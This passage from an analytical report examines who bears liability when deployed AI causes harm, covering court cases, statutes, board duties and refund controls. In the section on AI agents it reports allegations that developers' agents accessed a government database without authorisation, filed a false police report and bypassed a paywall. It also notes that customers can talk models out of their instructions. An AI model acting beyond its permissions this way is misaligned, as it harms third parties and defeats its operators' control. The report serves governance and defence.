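The Air Canada ruling is a final order, unlike most rulings on harm from AI, but it is a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal rather than a court, and that Air Canada defended itself badly. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms that it didn't submit. A company with clear terms and records of careful testing might do better.

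Rivers rejected the idea that the chatbot itself could be responsible, which supports Vogel's claim that a deployer can't blame its software. The problem for her stronger claim is that no developer took part in the case, and Rivers never considered whether a company that supplied the chatbot could be responsible. His decision doesn't show what would have happened if Air Canada had blamed a vendor.

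### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the human resources software vendor Workday for discrimination. He did not sue any of the employers he had applied to through its platform. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs this way from 2017 on and that every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

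Workday replied that it was only a software vendor, and that the discrimination laws cover employers. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), because the federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. An agent in this legal sense is a person or company acting on someone else's behalf, not software that can carry out tasks by itself. If employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting or advancing applicants, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be liable as their agent.

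At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, and employers who use it without knowing this. The lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, nobody seemed to be liable for the intentional discrimination in that case. This is a good argument against a simple "last touch" rule, because the company with the last touch may know the least about the tool.

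Her order repeats the older rule that employers can't escape liability by delegating work such as hiring to someone else. An employer that used a discriminatory tool could therefore be liable alongside the vendor.

The ruling came early in the case, when a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). She also rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

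In June 2026 Lin went further on the claims under California law. Workday argued that its liability had to depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin rejected this and held that a business acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. This too was a ruling on the complaint, so the plaintiffs still have to prove their facts.

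In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join the case as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which is based on the court filings. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for further classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it said would include millions of applicants.

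Workday's defence is close to Vogel's "last touch" argument. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says customers turn on and configure its screening features, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. If a court eventually accepts this defence, Vogel will have the ruling she needs to support her stronger claim. So far, Judge Lin has declined to dismiss the case on that basis.

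Workday says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected, so their results would look alike whether or not the software mattered. Workday has a stronger argument when it says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. Proving disparate impact by age requires comparing older applicants with younger ones. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 to decide whether applicants can sue together, not whether Workday discriminated.

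### Suits against chatbot developers

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Character.AI makes an app in which users talk to invented characters. The defendants asked for dismissal on several grounds, including that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), she allowed claims including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices but dismissed one for intentionally inflicting emotional distress. Futurism reported that she also allowed product liability claims.

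Character.AI was both developer and deployer, so it would be liable as either. Brittain (2025), in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, reported that Google had asked Conway to rule out any liability for helping Character.AI do what Garcia alleged, and that Conway refused. Google therefore had to stay in the case even though it didn't run the app, contrary to what a last-touch rule would predict.

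The parties in Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no court will decide whether Garcia was right. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial over a child's death would bring terrible publicity even if it won. The settlement shows that such claims can pressure developers, but it establishes no rule about when they must pay.

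Several questions that Conway left open could still defeat similar suits. They include whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and how to prove that it caused a suicide when many things influence one, according to a commentary published by AEI, a Washington think tank. Its author thinks free speech may be the biggest obstacle, and has argued that the Constitution protects chatbot output. Conway said only that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech.

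OpenAI now faces the largest group of these cases. Fortune (2026) described suits over the deaths of a 16-year-old in California and a 23-year-old in Texas, and OpenAI has denied that its product was responsible for the California death. In September 2026, the company asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This is an ordinary defence to a negligence claim, and it would work equally well for a deployer.

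Over two days in October 2026, eight state attorneys general and several private plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. That accusation is close to misrepresentation, and a court can rule on it without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. The eight states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they don't represent eight independent judgments that the case is strong. Florida had already sued in June, and the claims in all of these suits are allegations.

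### AI agents

Moffatt was about a chatbot that answered a question, and Mobley is about software that sorts applications. Neither is much of a guide to agents that send money or emails on a company's behalf, which were Vogel's subject in July. Agents also raise the question of authority, or whether a company is bound by an action its software took without an employee's approval.

The first lawsuits over AI agents that act without permission target developers. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' complaints against OpenAI cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa bases a separate claim on the company's testing of autonomous agents. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the defendants' agents gained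 unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, filed a false report with the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

The nonprofits are seeking a court order to change how the companies behave, not damages. Their complaint also contains little about ordinary deployers, and its main example, OpenAI's own test, involved none. If a retailer's agent did something similar while processing returns, the retailer would be a much more likely defendant, because the injured party could point to the retailer's instructions and permissions as well as to the model.

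### What legislators have done

In her October article for Fortune, Vogel cited a California statute and a proposal by US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy as evidence that the law was moving toward her position. Both measures cover developers as well as the companies that use AI.

The California statute, AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026) from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Moffatt had sued in California under this law, Air Canada could not have argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

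The statute removes only the defence that an AI system acted by itself, and it creates no new claim. An injured person still has to prove negligence, misrepresentation or another ground for liability. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault. For example, a retailer could argue that no reasonable company would have expected its AI agent to act as it did, and courts will have to work out how different that is from the banned defence. The retailer and its vendor can also blame each other. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

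The Hawley and Murphy proposal would extend the federal law against hacking to developers and operators whose AI agents recklessly cause damage, according to Vogel. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so it is harder to prove than carelessness. An operator that ignored repeated warnings about its agent might count as reckless, while one that tested it too little might not. The proposal has not become law, so no company is liable under it.

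Another US bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, would put duties only on deployers. Introduced in the Senate in June 2026, it would forbid employers to rely solely on automated systems for decisions such as hiring and firing, and would require human review. The bill is still in committee, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), despite the word "implementing" in the item's heading.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required both developers and deployers of systems used for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so it gave individuals no new right to sue. Legislators have since postponed and revised the law, so companies can no longer rely on the 2024 text to know what they must do. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy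 statement that cited Colorado's act as an example of a state law that federal law might override.

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for providers (its word for developers) and deployers. A deployer of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Providers have longer and more expensive duties, including risk management and technical documentation. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it takes on the provider's duties. An ordinary refund agent would normally not count as high-risk.

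None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed those for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Simmons & Simmons. Once they apply, a breach will lead mainly to fines from a regulator. An injured person who wants compensation will still have to claim under another law, although a deployer's failure to keep the required logs or supervise its system could help prove negligence.

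The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets rules on compensation for harm caused by defective products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so developers are liable for harm caused by defects even without proof that they were careless. An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer, so a deployer that heavily reworks a model may take on more liability than it realises.

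The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so neither Moffatt's fare nor a mistaken promise of a refund would qualify. EU legislators have just made it easier to sue developers for physical harm, but the directive will change little in many of the disputes over money that banks and retailers have with their customers.

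### A refund promised by mistake

In those disputes, the contract between deployer and vendor can matter more than any of the statutes. Suppose a retailer pays a vendor $120,000 a year for a customer-service agent, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The vendor installs a faulty update, and over a weekend the agent promises refunds of $600 each to 1,000 customers who aren't entitled to them.

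If the promises bind the retailer, it owes 1,000 × $600 = $600,000. Even if it proves that the vendor was entirely at fault and recovers the full $120,000, it still bears $480,000, or 80% of the loss.

Different contract terms give very different results. An indemnity, for example, is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims, and the parties can place it outside the liability cap.

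| Terms and fault | Vendor pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees, vendor fully at fault | $120,000 | $480,000 |
| Cap of three years' fees, vendor fully at fault | $360,000 | $240,000 |
| Indemnity for customers' claims, outside the cap | $600,000 | $0 |
| Vendor takes no responsibility for what the agent says | $0 | $600,000 |
| Cap of one year's fees, vendor 10% at fault | $60,000 | $540,000 |

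The last row assumes that the court divides the loss according to fault and then applies the cap. In that case, the vendor's payment reaches the one-year cap when it is 20% at fault, because 20% of the $600,000 loss is $120,000. The retailer recovers nothing more by proving that the vendor's share of the fault was higher. Once the vendor's share of the loss reaches the cap, a larger failure doesn't increase what it pays, so only the risk of losing customers gives it a further reason to prevent one.

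Even the full indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay. A start-up with $200,000 in the bank can't cover $600,000, whatever it has signed. Some contracts also require the retailer to indemnify the vendor against claims by the retailer's customers, so the retailer could bear the loss even if those customers sued only the vendor.

Vogel reported that in EqualAI's simulated crisis, the mock company's vendor contracts did not settle who is responsible when an AI agent makes a mistake. Such a gap is a problem, but it isn't always worse for the deployer than a clear answer. If the retailer's contract had no liability cap, the retailer could try to recover the whole $600,000 under general contract law. More often, though, a contract that doesn't mention agents probably still has a general cap, and the retailer finds out what the cap covers only after the failure.

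All these figures assume that the agent's promises are binding, which is far from certain. A customer who tricked the agent into offering a refund, or who must have realised that the offer was a mistake, would have a weak claim. Moffatt won by showing reliance on the chatbot's answer when buying the tickets. Many of the retailer's customers would have bought their goods before the agent promised a refund, so they would find it harder to show that the promise cost them money. If only 300 customers bought because of the promise, and each lost $600, the retailer would owe $180,000. After recovering the same $120,000, it would bear $60,000, an eighth of the original figure.

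A liability cap in a contract binds only the companies that agreed to it. The applicants suing Workday did not sign its contracts with employers, so a cap in those contracts would not limit what Workday might owe them. A vendor can cap what it owes a retailer for a bad refund promise much more easily than what it owes people outside the contract for discrimination or injury.

### Replacing developers or joining them

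Deployers' liability is mostly old law applied to new tools. Lin cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision for the rule that an employer can't avoid responsibility by delegating. Vendors have also long been at risk. Lin relied on a 1982 case in which an appeals court held a benefits administrator liable because its mortality tables gave men larger pensions than women. Deployers may well face more claims each year simply because more of them use AI for more things. Vogel's "increasingly" would then be true of the number of claims, without any change in how courts divide responsibility.

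The newer arguments mostly concern developers: whether a software vendor can be an employer's agent, whether a chatbot is a product, and whether a company is liable for AI agents that escape its tests. Plaintiffs have won early rulings on the first two questions but no final judgment. Developers may well win most of these cases.

Prominent lawsuits are also a biased sample, because lawyers prefer defendants with a lot of money and a death draws more attention than a wrong refund. If a bank pays an angry customer $600, no court issues a ruling. Moffatt's case is known only because the parties could not agree over a few hundred dollars and the tribunal published its reasons. Deployers may therefore bear a larger share of the total cost than court records suggest, especially if their contracts look like the retailer's, but nobody seems to have measured that share.

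On balance, deployers and developers can both be liable, and Vogel's advice is sounder than her account of the courts. A deployer should expect its customers to bring claims against it first, and should not count on recovering much from its vendor. But the vendor can still be liable, and a hospital or bank that assumed otherwise might not negotiate a higher cap on the vendor's liability, or keep the logs it would need to prove that the vendor was at fault.

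## Finding the AI in use and deciding who answers for it

A bank can negotiate a contract or keep logs only for an AI system it knows it has. That is why visibility comes first among Vogel's five areas, followed by accountability. Her advice on both is sound, although few companies will ever find all their AI, and naming a responsible person helps only if that person has the information and power to act. EqualAI's legal case to company directors is weaker. Directors who ignore AI completely run only a small risk of personal liability, and as of May 2026 no Delaware court had decided such a claim.

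### Building an AI inventory

An AI inventory is a maintained list of the AI systems an organisation uses, with the purpose, owner and risk of each. No single source shows everything that belongs on it, so a company has to combine several.

| Source | What it tends to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing records | Tools the company pays for, including those on expense claims | Free tools, and AI features added to software it already had |
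| Network logs | Web-based tools that staff open on company devices | Use on personal phones, and AI inside a service that staff already use |
| Staff surveys | Free tools, personal accounts, agents that staff have built | Whatever staff forget, don't recognise as AI or would rather not admit |
| Vendor disclosures | AI features in existing software, and the models behind them | Changes since the vendor answered, and vendors nobody asked |

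Each entry should describe the use as well as the tool, because the same language model can summarise meetings in one department and rank job applicants in another. The entry for the bank's refund agent might give its purpose, owner and vendor, the customer data it can read, the largest refund it can issue alone, and the date of its next review. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a similar written authorisation for every agent. The authorisation covers the agent's scope, authority and controls, the evidence that it is ready, its accountable owners, and how often they must renew the authorisation.

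The entry should also name the underlying model. The World Economic Forum points out that many of a company's agents may run on the same model, so one flaw can affect them all. If a bank has recorded which model each agent uses, it can look up the affected agents when a developer announces a flaw, rather than having to ask around.

The company should next sort the entries by risk, so that the few dangerous uses get most of the attention. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook* for boards, published in January 2026, suggests treating a use as high-risk when it plays a part in important decisions about education, employment, financial services, housing, health care or legal services. This is a good start and resembles the approach of Colorado's 2024 law, but it sorts mainly by the kind of decision, and some agents are dangerous because of what they can do. For example, a retailer's refund agent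 makes no decisions about anyone's job or home, but it could give away a lot of money in a weekend. The company should also ask what each system can pay, send, change or delete without a person's approval.

An inventory goes out of date quickly. New purchases are easy to catch, but existing entries also need revising when a vendor changes the model, an agent gains access to another system, an owner leaves or a project ends. The research firm Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027, according to the Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI*. If nobody closes a cancelled agent's accounts, it may still have access to customers' data.

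### What an inventory misses

Unapproved tools, or shadow AI, are the best-known gap. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (2025) cites a survey of full-time US employees in which 78% said they used AI tools in the office and 58% admitted giving sensitive company information to language models. Some of those employees presumably had permission, so 58% isn't the rate of shadow AI, but people also tend to under-report what might get them into trouble. In KPMG's *Boardroom Lens on Generative AI* (2025), about 45% of directors described their company's use of generative AI as ad hoc use by employees, apparently the most common answer.

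A ban can make shadow AI harder to find, because staff who fear punishment will switch to their own phones. An anonymous survey gets more honest answers, but the company then can't tell whom to ask for details. Letting staff declare their tools without penalty for a set period may work better, especially if the company offers an approved alternative.

Companies can overlook AI features added to software they already use. Suppose a vendor adds an AI assistant to the customer database a bank bought six years ago. The bank makes no new purchase, and its network logs show the same web address as before. Its security team approved the database before the assistant existed. Unless someone checks the vendor's release notes for AI features, the inventory will still describe the old product.

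Agents built by staff are even harder to find. An analyst can now use an approved platform to build an agent that reads a shared inbox and updates customer records, and colleagues may copy it because it saves them time. The company's purchasing records and logs show only the platform. The World Economic Forum proposes formal governance for such an agent once it connects to company systems, works across teams or takes actions with serious consequences. This threshold is sensible because it spares staff from filling in a form for every experiment, but it depends on the analyst noticing that the agent has crossed it and telling someone.

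### Estimating how many tools are missing

A company can roughly estimate how many AI tools it hasn't found. If its purchasing records show 25 tools, its network logs show 34, and 20 appear in both, it knows of 25 + 34 − 20 = 39 tools.

The purchasing records contain 20 of the 34 tools in the logs, or about 59%. If they contain the same share of all the tools in use, then 25 is about 59% of the total:

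estimated total = 25 × 34 ÷ 20 = 42.5

On this estimate, three or four tools are missing from both sources. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. Because the numbers here are small, the true total could easily be anything from 39 to about 47, even if the method works perfectly.

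The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that a tool in the purchasing records is as likely as any other tool to appear in the logs. This is often false. Tools that the company pays for mostly run on company laptops, so they tend to appear in both sources, while a free chatbot on somebody's phone appears in neither. This makes the overlap misleadingly large and the estimate too low. If staff used another 20 tools only on their phones, the real total would be at least 59, but both lists would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 42.5.

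The estimate can also be too high. Purchasing records may list a vendor's legal name while the logs list its web address. If an analyst failed to match two of the 20 shared tools, the company would seem to know of 41 tools, and the estimate would rise to 25 × 34 ÷ 18, or about 47.

The company can check this estimate against a third source. Suppose an anonymous staff survey turns up 12 tools, nine of them already among the 39. If the company knew of 39 tools out of 42.5, it should have recognised about 11 of the 12. Recognising only nine suggests it knows of three-quarters of its tools, which would put the total at about 52. Twelve tools are a small sample, but the company can start by looking into the three it didn't know about.

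None of this measures risk. Overlooking one agent that issues refunds could matter more than overlooking ten that summarise meetings. Once the easy sources run out, it is probably better to check what connects to the systems that hold money and customer records than to look for the last few chatbots.

### The board playbook and its figures

EqualAI's playbook, written with contributions from lawyers at WilmerHale, sets out four steps. First, the board finds out where the company uses AI and how risky each use is. Second, it organises itself to oversee that use. Third, it checks that management has suitable processes. For this step, EqualAI relies heavily on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary US government guidance. The fourth step is training, along with ways for staff and customers to raise concerns.

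EqualAI gives boards four options for organising oversight of AI: assign AI to one or more board committees and rewrite their charters, elect directors who understand AI, set up a committee from several departments that reports regularly to the board, or appoint a chief AI officer or chief AI governance officer. It adds that a company little affected by AI can adapt its existing channels. That qualification deserves more prominence, since a company with five low-risk tools doesn't need another executive.

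Most companies will find it difficult to elect directors who understand AI, so training the existing ones is more realistic. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* reports that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while the share with technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%.

To show that boards are behind, EqualAI says that 23% have audited where their company uses AI, 36% have adopted a formal AI governance framework and 6% have established AI metrics for management reporting. All three figures match a table in the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) from NACD, an association of corporate directors. The table is based on 146 respondents, so the percentages represent 33, 53 and 9 people.

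With so few respondents, the true share could by chance be anywhere from about 17% to 30% for audits and from 3% to 11% for metrics. The wording of the question matters more, because NACD asked what "your board" had done. A director whose compliance department kept an excellent AI inventory could truthfully have left the audit box empty. The 23% probably understates how many companies have looked for their AI, though it may overstate how many know what they have now, since a single audit in 2024 would count.

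EqualAI copied the three figures correctly but mislabeled a fourth. One of its graphics says 53% of boards have requested updates on AI governance, but NACD asked about data governance, as the playbook's text correctly states.

The 6% is the most worrying of these figures because more than 60% of the same respondents said their board set aside time to discuss AI. About ten times as many boards talk about AI as have settled which numbers they want from management. Directors can learn from a good presentation, but it doesn't show whether wrong refunds doubled last quarter. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) found a similar problem with risk in general, with gaps between how boards discuss it and the information they need.

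### What Delaware law demands of directors

Vogel's July warning was about what a company owes to outsiders. The playbook adds that directors are also at risk themselves, because shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. The most important rules come from Delaware, which is home to two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

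Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a 1996 Delaware case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to the company's central risks, and they must not knowingly ignore clear warnings, or "red flags". To win, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Yim, Cohen and Weiden (2026) explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that even gross negligence or recklessness is not enough. Judges rarely have direct evidence of what directors were thinking, so according to *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) these cases usually depend on what a court can infer from outside evidence.

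For years judges dismissed almost all Caremark claims early. The best-known exception is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose from a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. A shareholder alleged that Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it and required no reports on it from management, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The directors pointed out that the company complied with food regulations, but the court answered that nominal compliance didn't show that the board itself had any monitoring system (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

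The court allowed the suit to go ahead but did not find anyone liable. The case went to trial in February 2026. When the trial ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors "highly probable", although their testimony about how they monitored risks had raised eyebrows in court. Claims that survive dismissal can still be expensive. Bloomberg Law reported that a case about opioid shipments by the drug distributor Cencora settled for $111 million, and one about Meta's handling of user data for $190 million.

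In August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors and officers over a door plug that blew out of an airliner in flight. Workers had removed four bolts and not put them back, and a regulator later alleged 97 rule breaches in an audit. But the board had two committees for safety and compliance, and it discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from the board's regular reports. Yim and colleagues quote Justice Morgan Zurn's reply, "If everything is a red flag, then nothing is." She thought most of the warnings showed that the reporting system was working.

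This should reassure directors who fear that an AI inventory would mostly supply evidence to people suing them. An important exception is a 2025 case about Regions Bank. Yim and colleagues write that the court let a claim proceed because the board seemed to have spent a year and a half planning how to replace the revenue from illegal practices before ending them. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, distinguish business risks, which directors may weigh as they see fit, from clear legal obligations, which they may not choose to break. A board that learns its hiring software violates discrimination law can't keep using it to save money.

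No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI by 14 May 2026, when *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) called the matter unanswered. The closest case elsewhere is a shareholder's suit against Adobe's directors and officers, filed in a California federal court in April 2026. It alleges that they knowingly let Adobe train AI on pirated books, according to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026). That would be deliberate lawbreaking by a developer, so even a win for the shareholder would be a poor guide to how a court would treat a bank that never made a list of its chatbots.

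Much would depend on how central AI is to the company. Food safety was central at Blue Bell, which made ice cream. A model that approves all of a lender's loans might qualify, but a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours almost certainly wouldn't. Directors don't have to understand how a model works inside, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, but if they rely on officers or vendors who do, they have to keep checking that this reliance is reasonable.

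EqualAI's basic description of the duty is accurate. Its questions for boards, about a responsible committee, a regular schedule and a reporting protocol, closely follow the complaint against Blue Bell, so they are a good guide to what a plaintiff would look for. EqualAI also wrote that delay in addressing known compliance problems may support liability. That fits the Regions Bank case, though it has looked less like a trend since the Boeing ruling.

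Other statements are too confident. Jessica Lewis, a WilmerHale partner, says in the playbook that boards that assess their governance and improve their AI literacy now "will meet Delaware's oversight standards". Four months later she was one of the three lawyers who called the treatment of AI failures an unanswered question. Her prediction is probably close to right, because the Boeing ruling suggests that sincere, documented effort is usually enough. But a board without a chief AI officer or an AI framework isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, so Vogel's phrase "a legal and business imperative" overstates the legal requirement.

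The Delaware standard is also a poor measure of good governance. Boeing's directors met it even though, according to Yim and colleagues, some of the problems in their reports had not meaningfully improved. The standard protects only directors and officers, so a customer who relies on a chatbot's false answer can win a case against the company without proving anything about its board.

### From the board to the vendor manager

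Most AI failures will never reach a Delaware court, and the board is too far from daily operations to prevent them alone. Several people have to be accountable, each for specific decisions. For a refund agent, the chain of accountability might look like this.

| Role | What this person or body decides | Where the chain often breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Board | How much risk from AI the company will accept | Hears success stories and gets no figures |
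| Executive | Whether the agent may go live | Has the title but can't overrule the sales division |
| System owner | What the agent is for and which refunds it may issue | Changes jobs, and nobody takes over |
| Operator | When to step in or shut the agent off | Sees the problem but has no authority to act |
| Vendor manager | What the contract requires the vendor to report | Learns of an update but not which agents it affects |

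The retailer whose agent promised refunds to 1,000 customers over a weekend could have had all five people in place. Suppose the vendor announced its faulty update on Thursday in an email to the vendor manager, who worked in purchasing and didn't know that the refund agent used that model. The system owner therefore never tested the update. On Saturday an operator noticed the refunds and reported them, but only the system owner, who was on holiday, could shut the agent off. The losses continued until Monday even though everyone had done their own job.

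The failures all happen where one person's job meets another's, which an organisation chart doesn't show. The inventory can fix one of them by linking each vendor and model to the agents that depend on it, so the vendor manager knows whom to call. The contract can require the vendor to give notice before an update. The operator needs permission to stop the agent before explaining why, and the owner needs a deputy.

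Opaque models make the owner's job harder. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) note in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, their firm's summary of the same article, that it is often difficult to understand why a model behaves as it does, which complicates monitoring it and diagnosing failures. An owner may be unable to explain why an agent promised a particular refund, but somebody can always explain why the agent had the power to promise refunds at all. According to Brown, in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, this second question is the one a board will face after an incident.

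### When everyone is accountable

Vogel wants accountability across a company's leadership and divisions, but spreading it that widely could leave no one responsible. The World Economic Forum's list of those involved in a typical agent includes deployment owners, engineers, subject experts, risk and legal staff, human supervisors and human resources. After a failure, each group could reasonably blame another.

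Adding reviewers can make checking worse. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of an agent's faulty refund rules. The company replaces that person with three reviewers, who each catch only 40% because they relax when others are checking too. Together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so they catch slightly less than the single reviewer did. If each caught 60%, they would catch about 94% together. Sharing the work therefore helps as long as people don't relax too much. These figures assume that each reviewer's misses are independent of the others', which is optimistic.

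The World Economic Forum's answer is to name owners for defining the agent's role, granting it more authority, accepting the risk, supervising actions with serious consequences, and approving major changes. That mostly meets the objection, provided each decision has only one owner. For example, many people can advise on whether the agent should issue refunds of up to $600, but one person should make the final decision.

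Making one person responsible for AI can also cause problems. Other executives may blame a chief AI officer when something goes wrong, or division heads may decide that AI is no longer their concern, which is the attitude Vogel complains about. Clear roles can also increase an executive's legal exposure. In a 2025 Delaware case about the drug company Teligent, the court let oversight claims proceed against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer because regulatory compliance was part of their jobs, but dismissed those against the chief financial officer, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. The claims still required bad faith, so a conscientious officer has little to fear, but the case may give executives a reason to prefer vague job descriptions.

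So before a company holds the named person responsible for a system, it should give them the budget, the reports and the authority to stop it. It can test this with a rehearsal. If the refund agent's listed owner can't get it switched off on a Saturday night, the company has named an owner in its inventory without making anyone accountable.

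## Turning principles into controls and testing them over time

A typical AI policy might contain the sentence "a human stays in charge of important decisions". The owner of the bank's refund agent can't do much with it, because it doesn't specify which decisions are important, which human is in charge, or what happens when that person is unavailable. Vogel's third area, putting principles into practice, is meant to settle such questions. She told Fox Business that it includes communicating about problems as they arise, and that it depends on people inside the company trusting that they share accountability. Her fourth area, feedback loops, covers checking whether an AI system still works properly as it changes.

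Both are good advice, and the main published guidance on agents largely agrees with her about which controls a company needs. There is much less agreement about when a person has to approve an agent's action.

### From a principle to a refund limit

Suppose the bank's agent handles 20,000 refund requests a week. The bank could turn the principle into six things that somebody can check.

| Part | What the bank might decide | What can happen without it |
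|---|---|---|
| Rule | A supervisor approves every refund above $200, and any second refund to the same customer within 30 days | Each employee decides what counts as important |
| Permission setting | The payment system rejects larger refunds from the agent's account unless a supervisor has approved them | The agent misreads the rule and pays anyway |
| Approval step | The supervisor sees the amount, the reason and the customer's recent refunds on one screen | The supervisor approves requests without understanding them |
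| Log entry | The system records the request, the data the agent read, the model version, the approver and the payment | Nobody can explain the refund later |
| Escalation path | After 30 minutes without an answer, the request goes to the duty manager, and no money moves until someone decides | Requests wait all weekend |
| Person who can stop it | The operator on duty can suspend the agent, and its owner decides when to restart it | Losses continue while staff look for someone with authority |

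The permission setting matters most, because it still works when the agent has misunderstood everything else. If the bank relied on an instruction never to refund more than $200, the language model could misread it, and a persistent customer can sometimes talk a model out of following its instructions. The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2026) therefore advises companies to enforce limits through access controls where they can.

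A limit on single refunds is not enough, since the agent could pay $450 as three refunds of $150. The bank also needs a limit per customer and a limit per day. With a daily limit of $10,000, a faulty agent could pay out at most $20,000 over a weekend.

A payment limit alone wouldn't protect the retailer whose agent promised $600 each to 1,000 customers, because the agent could still promise money in a message. Air Canada lost its case over what its chatbot told a customer. The retailer would also need a check on outgoing messages, such as software that holds back any promise of money until the payment system has accepted the refund.

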